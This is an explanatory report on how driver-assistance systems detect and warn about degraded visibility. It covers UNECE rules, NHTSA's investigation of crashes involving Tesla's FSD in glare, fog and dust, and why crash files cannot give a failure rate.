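Manufacturers must describe the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions within which it can assist the driver as intended. The conditions to consider include fog, precipitation and light. When an active system detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". If it detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately, end the affected assistance in a controllable way and switch to stand-by.

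These duties depend on the system detecting its boundaries, but the regulation says only that it "shall aim to" do so. UNECE uses this wording for requirements that a system can't always meet. If a system can't detect a particular boundary, the manufacturer must document this and convince the approval authority that the limitation doesn't affect safe operation. A driver may therefore get no warning in conditions the system fails to recognise.

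The rules for failures are firmer. An active system must be able to detect and respond to failures that affect its safe operation, and UNECE names sensor blockage and misalignment as examples. It must alert the driver to a failure with at least a visual signal. If only some features fail, it must indicate which are unavailable or which still work. The definition of detection range also accounts for sensors deteriorating with age and use.

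The section on driver information lists what the system must communicate:

- whether it is active or on stand-by
- manoeuvres in progress and certain planned manoeuvres
- any action the driver needs to take
- boundaries it has reached or is approaching
- failures it has detected

None of these is a probability or a graded level of confidence, so a system can meet the requirements with status messages and warnings alone. The messages must be timely and unambiguous, and safety-relevant ones must have the highest priority. Manufacturers also need a strategy to prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by modes. They must provide free information outside the car about the system's capabilities and limits, in language that people without technical knowledge can understand.

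Similarly, the system must continuously display the speed limit it has determined, but it doesn't have to indicate how likely that limit is to be wrong. If the new limit is lower than the system's current maximum speed, the system must lower that maximum automatically. For most increases, the manufacturer must document how the system responds, which may include letting the driver confirm or reject the change. Asking for confirmation before speeding up would suit the decision example, in which wrongly speeding up is far worse than needlessly staying slow. However, the driver can correct a misreading only if they have seen the sign.

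Another rule limits where a continuous display would be useful. The system must monitor the driver's eyes, and the dashboard and instrument panel don't count as relevant to the driving task. Above 10 km/h, the system must ask a driver who looks away from the relevant areas for five seconds to look back at the road. A driver who studied an uncertainty display on the dashboard could therefore trigger this warning. Drivers of these cars would not benefit from the greater freedom to look away that Helldin and colleagues observed.

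### Newer rules and less active drivers

Since 2024, UNECE has extended what the systems may do. *UN R171* (2024), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, records a first series of amendments covering manoeuvres that the system starts itself and the omission of some requests to hold the steering wheel. The site's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports the adoption of a second series. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when a UNECE working party discussed the draft of that series, Norway's representative welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring but warned that it could bring assistance too close to automated driving. The site also records a further proposal to change the paragraphs on detecting system boundaries and informing the driver, so the wording of these duties may differ between versions.

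The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft after the working party endorsed it in January 2026. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that the new rules allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. ETSC argues that drivers pay less attention as systems become more capable, and that a camera can check whether they are looking ahead but not whether they are thinking about the road. UNECE acknowledges this limit of driver monitoring in the original regulation. A less attentive driver needs an earlier warning, so the perception system would have to detect its own deterioration sooner.

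## What crash investigations and road tests show about vehicles in use

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's cars detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver in time. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision and relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection function through a software update. This function has much the same purpose as a wrapper's scope check.

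### Nine crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. In one, a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3s, and one of those reports alleged an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, which it summarises in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026).

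Its table lists one death and one injured person. Press accounts differ, and Tesla North's *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (2026) gives one death and two injuries. The higher injury figure probably comes from a separate row of the table that counts injury incidents rather than injured people. That row lists two incidents, one of which may be the fatal crash.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view and/or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The conditions included glare and airborne material such as dust. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes involved each failure.

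The agency also found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The summary reports this for "additional crashes" identified in Tesla's responses, so it may not apply to all nine. Missed objects have no confidence score, so only a separate visibility check could have warned the driver.

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the car can't clear by itself, which excludes ordinary rain and darkness because the car has wipers and headlights. The investigation therefore covers only some of the conditions that researchers simulated for traffic signs.

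NHTSA separately investigated Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked car toward its owner. According to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), the agency identified two crashes in snowy car parks in which snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras and the system did not detect it. A blocked lens should be easier to recognise than thickening fog, since the snow stays in the same part of every frame. In January 2025, Tesla released updates to detect blocked cameras.

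### Tesla's update and the photon-counting claim

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

According to the analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. The analysis also implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. Nine crashes are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of crashes in poor visibility, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the update may have affected would run from about 7% to 70%.

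In the summary that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA raised concerns about degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim. Even if the claim is right, it covers only glare. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, so a different way of reading the sensor can't recover all the detail they remove. Very strong glare can also drive pixels to their maximum value, which leaves detail missing from the raw reading as well.

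Photon counting could also change the images that degradation detection receives, which would be a distribution shift caused by Tesla's own update. A threshold that Tesla tuned on the old images might then be too high or too low. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds because of photon counting.

The dispute over radar concerns the same weakness. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks. Jalopnik objects that the conditions in these crashes have little effect on radar.

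Musk's point about noise is plausible on a clear day, when an imprecise second sensor can make a good estimate worse. But in fog, the camera is less reliable than radar. A system could give radar little weight in clear conditions and more in fog, much as Tao and colleagues adjusted the weights of a camera and a laser scanner. It would need a good estimate of the camera's uncertainty to do this.

Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the preliminary evaluation. The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has requested the related messages, tests and safety assessments. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded about the nine crashes.

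### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, the agency asked for the quantities needed to judge a degradation detector.

NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much later it disengages. These delays matter because an alert can come before a crash but too late for the driver to prevent it. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and enters glare 150 metres before a stationary lorry. If the system needs 2 seconds to recognise the glare and another half second to show an alert, the car is 75 metres from the lorry when the alert appears. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres, so the driver has 11 metres, or less than 0.4 seconds, to react. If recognition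 took half a second instead of 2, the driver would have almost 1.9 seconds.

NHTSA also asks for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives from two versions of the detector, which it calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It requests the threshold that separates positives from negatives as well. The counts mean little without that threshold, as an invented test set of 200 degraded clips and 10,000 clear ones illustrates.

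| Alert threshold | Degraded, alert | Degraded, no alert | Clear, alert | Clear, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 20 | 500 | 9,500 |
| 0.7 | 130 | 70 | 50 | 9,950 |

Raising the threshold removes 90% of the false alerts but increases the share of missed degradation from 10% to 35%. Tesla may have had good reasons to reduce false alerts, because a car that brakes for no visible reason can cause a crash. NHTSA asks for a list of the changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, along with any effect on missed cases.

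The agency also asks how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. A large test set may contain very few examples of these conditions. With only 20 independent clips of dust, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 29% at best, the same as for the 20 vandalised signs.

NHTSA also asks which confidence value triggers each alert, whether the driver can dismiss it, and which studies of human behaviour influenced its design. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for the reasons and any tests of the effect on safety. Drivers may habituate less to a silent alert, but they can miss it more easily. The fatal crash happened in 2023, so the change can't have contributed to it. The UN rules for driver assistance, which the United States doesn't apply, also allow a purely visual alert for a failure.

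Drivers' expectations affect how they respond to any alert. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk answered a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this have less reason to take over when the view gets worse. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene.

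### Tesla's answers and what remains confidential

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 questions, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the questions on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the alert thresholds. The questions on timing, the yellow alert and the error counts were still due in August. As of early October 2026, there was no sign of a public reply from Tesla or further action by NHTSA.

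The most useful answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked for the same protection for marked data on 22 incidents, arguing that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm by revealing how its software works, which data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight incidents.

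A federal court has partly accepted this kind of argument. The Washington Post sued for access to Tesla safety records, and *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge allowed software versions, hardware versions and crash narratives to remain confidential. The judge did not accept that NHTSA had shown harm from releasing data on the operational design domain, the conditions for which a system is designed (close to what wrapper researchers call the target application scope). These data could help outsiders check whether a crash happened under those conditions, but without software versions, outsiders couldn't easily compare crashes before and after an update.

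The missing values also make it hard to explain why the warnings failed. The system may have estimated a low probability of error while the cameras were nearly blind, which would be overconfidence under distribution shift. The estimate may instead have risen but stayed below the alert threshold. Or the system may have detected the problem but alerted the driver too late or too discreetly. Better calibration would help in the first case, a lower threshold in the second, and an earlier or more noticeable alert in the third.

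### Why the crashes don't give a failure rate

NHTSA began with crashes, which are more likely when a warning fails, so even a good detector would look bad in crash files. Suppose cars encounter 100,000 episodes of degraded visibility. Drivers crash once in 100,000 episodes when they get a timely warning and once in 200 when they don't.

| Episodes with a timely warning | Expected crashes after a timely warning | Expected crashes without one | Share of crashes without one |
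|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 250 | 99.8% |

In both rows, most crashes lack a timely warning, although one detector is far better than the other. The crash totals clearly distinguish the two detectors, but only because the number of episodes is known. No public count exists of how often Tesla's FSD drove through glare, fog or dust without a crash. The nine cases are good evidence that the detector can fail in ordinary conditions, sometimes with serious consequences, but they don't establish whether it fails in one episode in ten or one in ten thousand.

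NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage from July 2024 onward, by car model and driving mode. These figures could be used to calculate a crash rate per kilometre for FSD as a whole, but not for FSD in fog or glare, because NHTSA didn't ask for mileage by visibility. They also wouldn't cover the period of the fatal crash. Tesla could probably estimate its mileage in poor visibility by matching the times and places of its cars' trips with weather records, much as Jöckel and Kläs did to choose realistic conditions for simulated signs. Low sun would be easier to reconstruct this way than a local cloud of dust.

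Larger crash counts have the same limitation. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was the highest monthly number so far, but it covers both FSD and the older Autopilot, in all weather. An increase could come from more dangerous software, more cars using it or more complete reporting.

Some crashes may also be missing from the files. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit into late crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed, and NHTSA planned to check whether any earlier reports were still outstanding. The files may also include some crashes that poor visibility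 did not cause, because NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash covers cases in which only the customer alleges poor visibility.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about these gaps (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They point out that the agency's standing order on crash reports doesn't require manufacturers to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that transmits data, so an automatic system may miss some of the worst ones. The senators are arguing for stricter rules and rely partly on a Reuters investigation, but NHTSA itself acknowledges that its crash data are not adjusted for distance travelled.

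The senators also criticise how Tesla decides whether FSD was involved in a crash. In its published safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active at impact or within the five seconds before it. NHTSA's standing order uses 30 seconds, and its July request uses 15. If a driver notices a lorry in the fog, takes control eight seconds before impact and still hits it, the crash counts under both of NHTSA's limits but not under Tesla's. In poor visibility, a driver may well recognise the danger late and take control only in the last few seconds, so the choice of limit could affect these crashes more than others.

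### What road tests of speed limit signs can add

NHTSA's documents give no error rate for reading traffic signs. In the European Union, Regulation 2021/1958 sets the approval rules for intelligent speed assistance, which tells drivers the current speed limit and warns them when they exceed it. A road test of such a system can record every sign the car passes, including those the system reads correctly. Crash files lack this total, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

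The result depends on whether the testers count signs or distance. Suppose a 100-kilometre route has 50 speed limit signs, and five of them mark 200-metre zones outside schools. A system that misreads only those five gets 10% of the signs wrong, but it displays the wrong limit for only one kilometre, so it is right for 99% of the distance. Its errors also occur where speeding is most dangerous. A system that misreads only one sign, at the start of a 10-kilometre stretch, would be right for 98% of the signs but only 90% of the distance.

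Such a test also measures the whole system rather than the sign classifier alone. Speed assistance can combine a camera with a digital map, and the map may correct a misread sign or replace a correct reading with an outdated limit. To evaluate an uncertainty estimate, testers would need the classifier's output and its estimated probability of error for every sign, as well as the limit shown on the dashboard.

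They would also have to drive a long way. Confirming the wrapper's lowest limit of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence would take about 960 different signs from the same group of conditions, all read correctly. With one new sign every two kilometres, collecting them would take roughly 1,900 kilometres of driving if every sign belonged to the group. If only 2% of the signs appeared in fog, collecting 960 signs in fog would take about 96,000 kilometres.
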